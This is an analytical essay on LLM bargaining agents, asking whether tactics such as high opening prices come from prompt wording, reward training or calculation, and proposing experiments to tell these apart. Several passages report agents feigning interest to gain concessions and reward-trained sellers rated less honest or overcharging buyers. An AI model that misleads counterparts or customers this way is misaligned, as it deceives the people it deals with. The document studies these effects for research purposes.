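The tactic may also have come partly from planning during the conversation. The agent in the example generated 10 possible messages, simulated five continuations of each, and sent the message with the best expected score. Lewis and colleagues found "numerous cases" of feigned interest but didn't compare how often it occurred with and without planning. The survey *AI Deception* (2023) later described the agent as having a "deceptive plan". The agent did plan, in that it searched for messages that led to more points, but the search didn't represent what the human believed.

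The agent also had a less famous habit that may be better evidence of a new tactic, since few negotiation manuals would recommend it. It often began a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counteroffer, which human partners found frustrating. Lewis and colleagues suggest that it had learned from the dialogues that people rarely keep bargaining after such words.

The reward-trained agent had practised against a frozen copy of the imitation model, and what it learned didn't transfer well to people. Without look-ahead planning, it averaged 7.1 points against that model but 4.3 against humans, slightly less than the 4.7 the imitation model scored against humans. One reason was that it tended to repeat the same demand, which worked better on the model than on people.

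### A buyer that learned to open at $10

The 2026 study *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* used the reward formula above, with a penalty of −1 for offering more than the budget. The buyer was Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba that had already been pretrained and instruction-tuned. In each round of training, it negotiated eight times for each of 64 products. The seller was a copy of the same model without the reinforcement learning.

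The researchers describe four phases over 60 rounds. At first the buyer opened close to its budget, but by round 12 its opening offers had fallen sharply. From round 12 to round 20 they were so low that many negotiations failed. The buyer then raised its opening offers a little, and the deal rate recovered. After round 30 the opening offers fell again, but about 90% of negotiations still ended in a deal.

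| Buyer | Average reward | Deals reached | Share of gains when a deal was reached | Over-budget offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B before training | 0.01 | 73% | 24% | 10% |
| Qwen3-30B after training | 0.77 | 92% | 84% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.40 | 92% | 44% | 0% |

The prompt told the buyer throughout to "spend as little money as possible". Even so, the untrained model, with $56 to spend on a $70 cologne, opened at $50 and soon paid the full $56. The goal wording alone was not enough to make this model open with an aggressive offer.

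However, the prompt was biased toward low offers. To illustrate the reply format, it included a sample message about an apple: "Hello, I'm tight on budget. can you sell it for 10$?" After training, the buyer opened the cologne negotiation with "Can you sell it for $10? I'm really tight on budget." The resemblance is unlikely to be a coincidence. The untrained buyer had the same example and didn't follow it, so the reward caused the change, but perhaps partly by teaching the model to copy a line from its instructions. Retraining with a different price and excuse in the example would show how much the buyer copied.

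The researchers attribute the fourth phase to "advanced persuasion", but a buyer could get the same results by learning how far this particular seller would drop its price. In the cologne negotiation, the buyer made only thin arguments, saying that its budget was tight, that $25 was fair and that $30 was its best offer. Its average reward fell from 0.77 to 0.41 against a GPT-5.4 seller it had not faced before, which suggests that some of its skill was specific to its training partner. But 0.41 was still more than twice what a GPT-5.4 buyer earned against the same seller, which means much of the skill carried over. These results don't show whether the buyer would stop opening with a low offer if doing so no longer increased its reward. The test of strategy against habit is needed for that.

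In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, the same team (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) then trained a seller to deal with several buyers at once, with too few messages to bargain fully with all of them. General-purpose models tended to fixate on the highest early bid. The trained seller learned to anchor prices and to sound out other buyers, who might have larger budgets. Sounding out buyers is less likely than a high asking price to come from a stock haggling phrase, because it responds to the particular problem the seller faced.

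### Reward training that made bargainers softer

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), the Yale study of 15,000 negotiations, reached a different result. It began with a tournament in which five leading models each played buyer and seller against every model, including themselves. Sellers running on OpenAI's o3 opened at 3.04 times their minimum price on average, while the other four models opened at about twice theirs. The o3 sellers took 77% of the gains when they made a deal and closed the most deals, 95.6% of those that were possible. They conceded quickly after opening high, which may be why the high opening rarely prevented a deal.

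The system prompt recommended aggressive anchoring to every agent, so these openings were at least partly scripted. But the shared prompt can't explain why o3 opened so much higher than the rest.

Bergemann and colleagues then trained two small Qwen3 models, first to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had conducted with itself, and then for reward against GPT-4.1. Imitation made the models tougher, and reward training undid the change. As a buyer facing GPT-4.1, the 8-billion-parameter model took 22.4% of the gains in its deals before training, 40.8% after imitation and 20.4% after reward training. As a seller, the 14-billion-parameter model closed 97.3% of possible deals before training, 49.3% after imitation and 99.0% after reward training.

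The researchers blame the reward. An agent earned nothing for profit if it walked away from a bad offer or accepted a loss. Only a profitable deal earned more, so training favoured closing. This is probably part of the explanation, but not all of it. After imitation, the smaller buyer closed about 70% of possible deals and took 40.8% of the gains in them, or roughly 28% on average when failed talks count as zero. After reward training, it could have averaged at most 20.4%, even if it had closed every deal. Reward training therefore lowered the profit it was supposed to raise. The full reward also gave up to 1.5 of its 2.5 points for correctly written commands and consistent offers, and the agent may have learned to pursue those points at the expense of profit. Whatever the cause, training on a reward that includes profit doesn't reliably produce tough bargaining.

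### Trained for profit and rated less honest

*Used Car Salesbots?* by Miceli-Barone and colleagues tests the reward's influence better than the cologne buyer does, because its prompt doesn't ask for the best possible price. One seller's persona even aimed for "a modest profit". The researchers used two methods to train Qwen3-8B, rewarding it for its own share of the gains, and compared it with the untrained model on the same scenarios.

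Training the buyer lowered the average price by about 45% of the gap between the two limits, which for the lamp would be $9. Training the seller raised it by 35% of the gap with one method and 47% with the other. With the second method, the average sale price was slightly above the buyer's maximum, so the untrained buyer typically lost money. The reward encouraged this because it had no upper limit, so the seller earned more than a full share when the price exceeded the buyer's maximum. In the cologne experiment, by contrast, a program blocked any offer from the seller that was below its cost, so the buyer couldn't profit from that kind of mistake.

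The study's judge, GPT-5.2, also rated the trained agents as less honest on its 0-to-4 scale. In the conditions used for training, buyers' scores fell by about 0.35 and sellers' by 0.44 or 0.72, depending on the method. The reward had no term for honesty, and misleading the other side appears to have become more common because it accompanied better prices.

Some of that fall may reflect the prices themselves, since the judge saw the offers along with the messages. In a sale of salt, the untrained seller spoke of a fair price and asked for $5.50, and the judge gave it a 2. A seller from a version trained in both roles used nearly the same bland language in its first message but asked for $7.00, when its minimum was $4.52 and the buyer's maximum was $6.17, and the judge gave it a 0. If the judge treated a high asking price as a misleading claim about the seller's limit, the lower honesty scores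 partly reflect higher opening prices. Having a judge score the messages without the offers could separate the two effects.

### Selecting a tactic or creating one

Sceptics can accept all these results and still deny that training through reward created any new tactics. Such training can only strengthen behaviour that the model already produces at least occasionally, so pretraining may have supplied the tactic and the reward may only have made it common.

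Much of the evidence for this view comes from mathematics. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) reviews work by Yue and colleagues, who found that models without reward training often catch up with trained ones when both get many attempts at a problem. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level problems that a small model got wrong before reward training and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 at least once when given 64 attempts at each. Much longer training did bring a modest but real gain in reasoning.

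On tasks with many steps, training may do more than make existing successes more frequent. *KARL* (2026) trained an agent to work through knowledge tasks, and the agent's best score in two attempts exceeded the original model's best in sixteen. If training had only made existing successes more frequent, the original model should have caught up as its attempts increased. But sixteen attempts aren't many, and a behaviour that occurs in 1% of attempts will be absent from all sixteen about 85% of the time.

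*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that reward alone mostly makes rare behaviour more frequent, but that it can help create new behaviour when combined with search, interaction or new information. Bargaining always involves interaction, and Lewis and colleagues' agent also used search.

The sceptics are probably right about low opening offers. An opening offer is one number, and a model that usually offers $50 will sometimes offer much less. Such offers became common within 12 rounds of training, which would be hard to explain if the untrained model never made them. The sellers that Takenami and colleagues studied also opened high when prompted to, so those models were already able to do it but didn't by default.

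The case is less clear for a tactic that takes a whole conversation. Suppose it requires six particular messages, and before reward training the model would send each with a probability of one in ten. It would produce the full sequence about once in a million negotiations, while the cologne buyer's entire training took about 31,000. Training could still reach the sequence by making one step more common, then the next. The model would have learned every step in earlier training but almost never combined them. Whether reward training selected or created the tactic depends on whether one counts individual steps or whole tactics.

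The most useful evidence would be how often each tactic occurred before training. Researchers could run the untrained buyer 10,000 times under the same prompt and count the very low opening offers. If 2% of runs had one, the reward selected it. If none did, the true rate would almost certainly be below 0.03%, and the case for selection would be much weaker. Researchers could also insert a $10 opening offer into the untrained buyer's conversation and let the buyer continue. If it then bargained as well as the trained buyer, training had changed little beyond the opening offer. The four-phase study reports average opening offers but neither of these tests. For the 2017 agent, the workers' dialogues are public, so anyone could count how often the workers asked for worthless items and then gave them up.

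Even if training only selects a tactic the model already had, the prompt's wording alone did not produce it.

### The reward as an instruction

People write the reward, and it specifies what a model should achieve, much as a goal stated in a prompt does. Rewarding a buyer for the gap between its budget and the price amounts to instructing it to pay as little as possible. If a failed negotiation scores zero, the buyer loses only the gain it would have made from a deal. A tactic learned this way is unscripted in the same sense as the card seller's high opening offer.

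Other rewards would teach other tactics. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026), 180 people chose the better of two negotiations. Profit alone predicted their choices less well than a score that also counted how far the buyer moved the seller's price and whether it got the item it wanted. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) used reward training to make models less deceptive, and the game of books, hats and balls was among its tasks.

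Even a small technical choice that nobody would think of as an instruction about honesty can affect how honest an agent becomes. Miceli-Barone and colleagues normally ranked each negotiation against others for the same item and trained on the ranks. When they used the raw profits instead, buyer honesty under one method fell by 0.18 rather than 0.36, while the price advantage shrank only from 46% to 40% of the gap.

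Training on a reward changes a model's weights, so deleting a phrase from the prompt can't remove its effect. A shop could buy a sales agent trained only on profit, give it a polite prompt that never mentions price, and still find that it overcharged customers. To know what the agent had been set up to do, the shop would need to see the reward formula as well as the prompt.

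## Experiments that would tell the explanations apart

At least six things could lead a seller with a $20 minimum to open at $50. The wording of the goal may push the price up, and so may the persona or the wider framing, such as a dealer at a convention. The buyer's messages may elicit the high price. The model may know roughly what such a card sells for. It may be following a haggling routine from its training, whatever the circumstances, or it may have calculated from the situation that opening high would get a better deal. All six explanations fit a transcript in which the seller asks for $50, but they predict different effects on the opening price when an experimenter changes the setup.

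| Explanation | Delete the goal phrase | Remove the dealer and convention | Make the buyer neutral | Sell an invented good | Make a high opening lose money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal wording | Falls | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Persona or framing | Same | Falls | Same | Same | Same |
| The buyer's messages | Same | Same | Changes | Same | Same |
| Known market price | Same | Same | Same | Changes | Same |
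| Learned haggling routine | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Calculation from the situation | May fall | Same | May change | Same | Falls |

Each row describes one explanation acting alone, but in practice more than one probably acts at once. For example, a seller may calculate only because the phrase gave it something to maximise, and then its price would fall in both the first and last columns.

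The haggling routine is the hardest of the six explanations to confirm because it predicts no change anywhere. An experiment with too few runs will also find no change, so that result supports the routine only if the experiment was large enough to detect the changes that the other explanations predict.

### The effect of a phrase

The effect of a phrase is the difference it makes to how often a tactic appears, for the same model in the same situation:

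effect = share of runs with the tactic when the phrase is present − share when it is absent

If a model opens high in 80% of runs when the prompt includes "haggle for the highest price possible" and in 50% when it doesn't, the phrase has an effect of 30 percentage points. By this definition, a phrase can partly induce a tactic, and the 50% rate without the phrase needs another explanation.

Counting high openings requires a cut-off, which the experimenter should choose before seeing any results. Measuring the size of the opening avoids the problem. The opening markup is:

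markup = (opening price − minimum) / minimum

An opening of $50 against a minimum of $20 gives 30/20, or 1.5. A seller that opens at its minimum scores 0.

The markup can also be used to check how much an irrelevant change moves the results. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) multiplied every payoff in a game by ten, which alters no player's best move, and found that five commercial models cooperated at substantially different rates. Fish and colleagues varied the currency scale in their pricing experiments because they saw no reason to assume that language models are neutral to units. In a sale of an invented good, a seller with a $200 minimum should open at the same average markup as a seller with a $20 minimum. If the higher minimum moves the markup by 0.2, then a prompt phrase that also moves it by 0.2 has no more effect than an irrelevant change.

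### Rebuilding the card sale

Junprung published the prompts for the 2023 card sale, so anyone can rebuild it and change one thing at a time. Three changes, each with two settings, give eight conditions:

- The seller's prompt either includes "but haggle for the highest price possible" or omits it. The $20 minimum stays.
- The seller offers either the Charizard card or an invented collectible, say a "Torvane tile", at a convention for people who collect them.
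- The buyer is either rude or neutral.

Scripting the buyer's lines removes the variation that comes from having a language model write them. The experimenter can also script the seller's first reply, which confirms that the item is in stock, so that every run starts from the same few lines and the model only has to name its price. Both buyers should ask the same question and differ only in manner, as in "What's your price?" and "I'm not here to waste my time. What's your price?" The original buyer demanded a rock-bottom price, which is a different question as well as a ruder one, so that demand should be tested separately.

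A buyer with a fixed script is enough for studying the opening price, but testing whether a high opening raises the final price requires a buyer that reacts to offers, preferably by a known rule. *TERMS-Bench* uses a simulated counterpart with a hidden price limit, a degree of urgency and a stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive), and a program chooses its offers. The tone of the counterpart's messages can vary without changing the price the program has chosen. Thirteen agents each faced the same 1,800 simulated negotiations, so differences between their results come from the agents. A buyer built this way could be rude without offering less, whereas a language model told to be rude may also lower its offers.

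Suppose the eight conditions gave the average opening prices below. The numbers are invented.

| Good and buyer | Phrase present | Phrase absent | Effect of the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charizard, rude buyer | $50 (markup 1.5) | $46 (1.3) | $4 |
| Charizard, neutral buyer | $48 (1.4) | $44 (1.2) | $4 |
| Torvane tile, rude buyer | $40 (1.0) | $30 (0.5) | $10 |
| Torvane tile, neutral buyer | $38 (0.9) | $28 (0.4) | $10 |

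The four Charizard prices average $47 and the four tile prices average $34, so the effect of the good is $13. The same method gives $7 for the phrase and $2 for the buyer's manner.

On these numbers, what the model has learned about Charizard card prices would explain more of the $50 than the goal phrase does. The phrase adds $7 on average, but it adds $4 to the price of a familiar card and $10 to the price of an unfamiliar tile, so it would have more influence where the model had less information about what to charge. Deleting the phrase would then make little difference to a company selling well-known products but a large one to a company selling one-off items.

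The prompt induced the $13 too, because "Charizard" is a word in the prompt, but a shop has to name the product it is selling.

The last number in the table matters most for the dispute over autonomy. Even with an unknown product, a polite buyer and no instruction to seek a high price, the seller would ask $28, which is $8 above its minimum. The dealer persona, a haggling routine and a calculation could each explain that $8, and these eight conditions can't distinguish between them.

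### How many runs each condition needs

Opening prices vary from run to run, so a small experiment can find a difference that isn't there or miss one that is. The usual formula for comparing two averages, as *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives it, is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2*s*² / *d*²

*n* is the number of runs in each condition, *s* is the standard deviation of the opening price within a condition, and *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no real difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size *d*. They add up to 2.8, and 2 × 2.8² is about 15.7, so the formula shortens to roughly 16*s*²/*d*². If *s* is $15 and *d* is $5, each condition needs 16 × 225 / 25 = 144 runs. Halving *d* to $2.50 quadruples the number to 576.

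Each run of the rebuilt sale can serve several comparisons. With 36 runs in each of the eight conditions, 144 runs have the phrase and 144 lack it, and the same 288 runs also compare the two goods and the two buyers. That is enough to detect the phrase's average effect of $7, but detecting the $2 effect of rudeness would take about 900 runs in each group. Confirming that the phrase matters more for the tile than for the card, a $6 difference in its effect, would take about 800 runs in total.

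An experiment often needs more runs if it counts high openings instead of averaging prices. For a yes-or-no outcome that occurs about half the time, the standard deviation is 0.5, so detecting a change of 10 percentage points requires 16 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 400 runs per condition.

These figures assume that *s* is known, but it has to be estimated from a pilot. It may be zero, as in Lee's pricing markets, where every Claude Haiku 4.5 seller opened at exactly 2.50. The formula then implies that one run per condition is enough, which is correct for that exact prompt but misleading for any other wording.

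### Paraphrases

Repeating one prompt thousands of times reveals how a model responds to that prompt. A claim about an instruction to seek the highest price is broader, since people could word the instruction in many ways, and more runs of a single wording can't support it. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, treats the wordings in an experiment as a random sample of those a researcher might have used. For one model and one good, a simplified version of Messing's formula is:

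variance of the average = *w*² / *V* + *s*² / (*V* × *R*)

*V* is the number of wordings, *R* the number of runs per wording, *w* the standard deviation between wordings and *s* the standard deviation between runs. If *s* is again $15 and *w* is $6, using one wording for all 144 runs gives the average opening price a standard error of about $6.10, too large to detect a $5 effect. If the 144 runs are divided equally among 12 wordings, the standard error falls to about $2.10.

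The comparison improves further if each of the twelve wordings appears once with the goal phrase and once without, because any effect a wording has on both versions then cancels out. The paraphrases have to keep the task, the answer format and the amount of reasoning the same, since changing any of these would make it a different experiment.

Wording doesn't always matter this much. When Messing had models judge whether answers were safe, prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance and the choice of judge for 43.8%. A small pilot that varies all the factors at once is the practical way to find the sources of variation before running the full experiment.

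*The PIMMUR Principles* used paraphrases to check its experiment on false news. Deleting the instruction to show confirmation bias cut belief in the story by 23.3 percentage points with the original wording and by 16.1 points when both versions of the prompt were reworded. The effect remained, but its size depended partly on the wording.

The same experiment also tested the reverse instruction, which told agents to favour information that contradicted their beliefs. The card sale could use a reversed instruction too, with the seller's prompt saying that a quick sale matters more than the price. If the opening price barely moved even then, the goal wording would have almost no effect on the model, and the result could not be explained by a change as slight as deleting a phrase.

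### Dividing the variation among model, prompt and chance

An experiment with several models and several prompts can also show how much of the variation in opening prices comes from each. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, describe each result as a sum:

*Y* = *μ* + *α*ₘ + *β*ₚ + (*αβ*)ₘₚ + *ε*

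*μ* is the overall average, *α*ₘ is model *m*'s difference from that average, and *β*ₚ is prompt *p*'s difference from it. (*αβ*)ₘₚ is the interaction, the effect specific to that model with that prompt, and *ε* is random variation. Haase and colleagues asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with 10 prompts and 100 runs of each combination, and scored the answers for originality and number of ideas.

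| Source of variation | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Interaction | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Chance | 10.6% | 33.7% |

The same runs support opposite conclusions about prompts, depending on what one measures. This could easily be true of bargaining too. A goal phrase might explain much of the variation in opening prices but almost none in the number of rounds.

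If prompts accounted for a large share of the variation in opening offers, that would favour the view that wording induces high openings. A large share for models would point to training. A large interaction would mean that the effect of wording depends on the model, and that both sides were generalising from the models they happened to test. For example, if one model opens at $50 with a certain phrase in its prompt and $30 without it, while another opens at $40 either way, the phrase's average effect is $10, but its actual effect is $20 on the first model and zero on the second.

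These shares depend on what the experimenter chose to vary. In Liang and Xu's supply-contract negotiations, the patience levels in the prompt accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how the two sides divided the gains. Those levels were as far apart as 0.4 and 0.9. If they had been 0.8 and 0.9, the share would almost certainly have been smaller, even with the same models behaving in the same way. Haase and colleagues' prompt variations ranged from a few spelling mistakes to "You are the most creative person on the planet", and the minor rewordings hardly affected originality. If they had tested only minor rewordings, the prompts' share would have been much smaller.

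This calculation needs repeated runs of each combination, because with only one run, chance variation can't be separated from the other sources of variation. For this reason, *Brittlebench* (2026), which measures how sensitive models are to changes in wording, treats its estimate of the prompt's effect as an upper limit.

### A sale in which opening high loses

None of the changes so far can show whether an agent is following a haggling routine or calculating its price, because opening high makes sense in all of them. Distinguishing the two requires a sale in which opening high is a poor strategy. A better test would also use a best price that appears nowhere in the prompt, since a seller told that the buyer can pay at most $40 may ask for $39 only because the prompt contains that limit.

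Suppose the seller can name one price, with no counteroffers. The prompt states that the buyer will certainly pay $20, the seller's minimum, and that every extra dollar lowers the chance of a sale by 4 percentage points. The seller's aim is the highest average profit. If it asks *x* dollars above its minimum, its average profit is:

*x* × (1 − 0.04*x*)

This is highest when *x* is 12.5, so the seller should ask $32.50. A price of $50 never sells. If the 4 points become 2, which describes a more tolerant buyer, the best price rises to $45, and an opening of $50 earns $12 on average, nearly the maximum of $12.50. A seller that asks both buyers for $50 therefore looks shrewd with the tolerant one but earns nothing from the other. If it instead asks the tolerant buyer for about $45 and the other for about $32.50, it is calculating its price from the buyer's tolerance.

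This sale resembles a homework problem more than a negotiation, so a model might calculate here but fall back on routine with an ordinary customer. An intermediate version could state the rule in words, for instance that this buyer tends to walk away from prices that sound silly, and then let the two sides bargain.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) applies the same idea to well-known games. In one version of each game, it changes the payoffs so that the result people usually produce no longer earns the most points. In the ultimatum game, for example, the player who receives an offer gets 40 points for refusing it, instead of nothing, so a player who follows the payoffs should refuse an offer of 37. The study classifies each model as following the payoffs, following the remembered script, or mixed. It also presents a fixed schedule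 of offers from 10 to 50 points, because a model playing against itself might never make the offers that show which it follows. A bargaining experiment needs the same precaution, because if two copies of a model always settle near the midpoint, the experiment doesn't show how the seller would respond to a stubborn buyer.

Some evidence suggests that wording matters less when the situation has a clear best move. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested models with 12 wordings and varying prizes on matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. When the prizes favoured one choice and the models reasoned before answering, the wordings produced significantly different play in only 3 of 42 tests, about as many as expected by chance. If the goal phrase still raised the opening price in a sale where the seller could calculate the best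 price, that would be stronger evidence that goal wording has an effect than the same result in the card sale, where the seller has to guess.

### Models without instruction tuning

If a model that has only been pretrained opens with a high demand, later training isn't needed to explain the tactic. Such a model is hard to test in conversation because it tends to ramble.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, avoided this problem by not requiring conversation. They gave each model the rules, the dialogue so far and a form that broke off just before the decision, then read the probability of each possible next word. For the card sale, the text could end with "Asking price: $", and the experimenter could read the probabilities the model gives to 25, 50 or 100. However, they discarded pairs of models if either put less than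 80% of its probability on permitted answers, and when they replaced the form with natural language, the untuned models mostly failed this test.

One study compared 120 untuned models with tuned versions of the same models, using more than 10,000 human decisions from bargaining and other games. In games with several rounds, the untuned version predicted people's choices better in 213 of 235 comparisons. The tuned versions did better in the opening round. The study tested predictions of people's choices, so it doesn't show how either kind of model would open when bargaining itself. The results suggest that tuning affects first moves differently from later ones, and that experimenters should measure openings and concessions separately.

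Tuning usually combines instruction tuning with training on people's preferences, so a difference between the two versions could come from either or both. Where a developer has published the model at each stage, researchers can test the stages one by one.

### Asking about recognition separately

A test of whether the model recognises the experiment belongs in a separate conversation. Asking before the sale would reveal to the seller that it is in an experiment, and if the question came afterwards, the model could infer the topic from its own haggling. Even if the model recognises the experiment, this may not affect how it bargains.

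*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* asks models outside the game whether they recognize the experiment, and in some runs also names the experiment in the prompt. The same could be done in the card sale by telling half the sellers that this is a study of anchoring in negotiation. If they opened no differently from the rest, it would be hard to argue that the others had been influenced by recognizing the experiment without saying so. If they opened higher, recognition could matter.

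### No prompt is neutral

One objection to these experiments is that there is no neutral prompt to compare with. Deleting the goal phrase leaves a prompt that still mentions a dealer, a sale and a minimum price, any of which could encourage haggling. An empty prompt isn't neutral either, because the model then does whatever its developer trained it to do by default.

The objection is correct, so no experiment can show how an agent bargains when nothing in its prompt influences it. But the effect of a phrase can be measured by comparing two prompts, and neither has to be neutral. The important question is whether the difference stays the same when the rest of the prompt changes. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) proposes a test of this but hasn't yet run it in full. It would present one game, with the same payoffs each time, as a bare payoff table, a neutral story, a cooperative story, a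 competitive story and a role to play. If the goal phrase raised the markup by about the same amount in every version, the lack of a neutral prompt would hardly matter. If the effect ranged from nothing to $10, as it might, the result should be reported as that range.

### Deleting a phrase changes what the rest means

A second, more serious objection is that deleting the goal phrase may also change how the model interprets "at least $20." The figure reads as a floor when the goal phrase is present, but without that phrase a model may take it as roughly what the owner wants, or as a hint about what the card is worth.

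Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, measured this problem with simulated shoppers. They gave GPT-4o-mini the price of a grocery product and asked it to fill in details the prompt had left out. When they raised the price, the model also supplied higher prices for the shopper's last purchase and for a competing product, so the experiment changed more than the one price it was meant to change. The simulated shoppers also bought less when the product was very cheap, but the human participants did not.

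Adding the missing details to the prompt, the obvious remedy, can itself distort behavior. When Gui and Toubia stated the price of a competing drink, simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than the competitor and never otherwise. Real shoppers are less rigid. Similarly, a seller agent whose prompt explains that $20 is a floor, not the card's value, may give the floor more weight than a real dealer would.

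Gui and Toubia's solution is to tell the model about the experiment, including that the price was set at random. This improved predictions with every model they tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. The method suits research that uses a model to predict people, but it is poorly suited to studies of bargaining agents. Those studies examine the model's own behaviour, and telling the model about the experiment creates the awareness that a recognition test is meant to detect.

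Their fill-in-the-blank questions are more useful here. Researchers could show a model each version of the seller's prompt in a separate conversation and ask what the card is worth and how much the owner cares about the price. If deleting the phrase lowers the model's estimate of the card's value, part of the phrase's effect comes from changing that estimate. Researchers could measure that part by stating the card's value in both versions.

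This objection matters mainly to someone who wants to know why the price fell. A company that wants to know what will happen if it deletes the phrase needs to measure the whole effect, including any change in how the model interprets the other sentences.

### Invented goods resemble real ones

The Torvane tile is made up, but a model that reads about a collectible on sale at a convention will probably associate the tile with trading cards and may price it accordingly. A stranger name won't help much if the setting still suggests a familiar product.

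Researchers can reduce the problem by using several invented goods, some sold at conventions and others as industrial parts or farm supplies, and by asking the model in a separate conversation what each is worth. They can also state the market price and vary it, rather than trying to hide it. One group of sellers could read that Torvane tiles usually sell for $25, another that they sell for $60, and a third that they sell for $250, with the same $20 minimum for every seller. If the opening price closely follows these figures, the seller is basing it on the market price, but if it stays near $50, something else is setting it.

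That works for prices but not for haggling, because the model can still recognise the sale of an odd product as a sale. Only a sale in which the usual opening leads to a worse result can show whether the model is following a routine.
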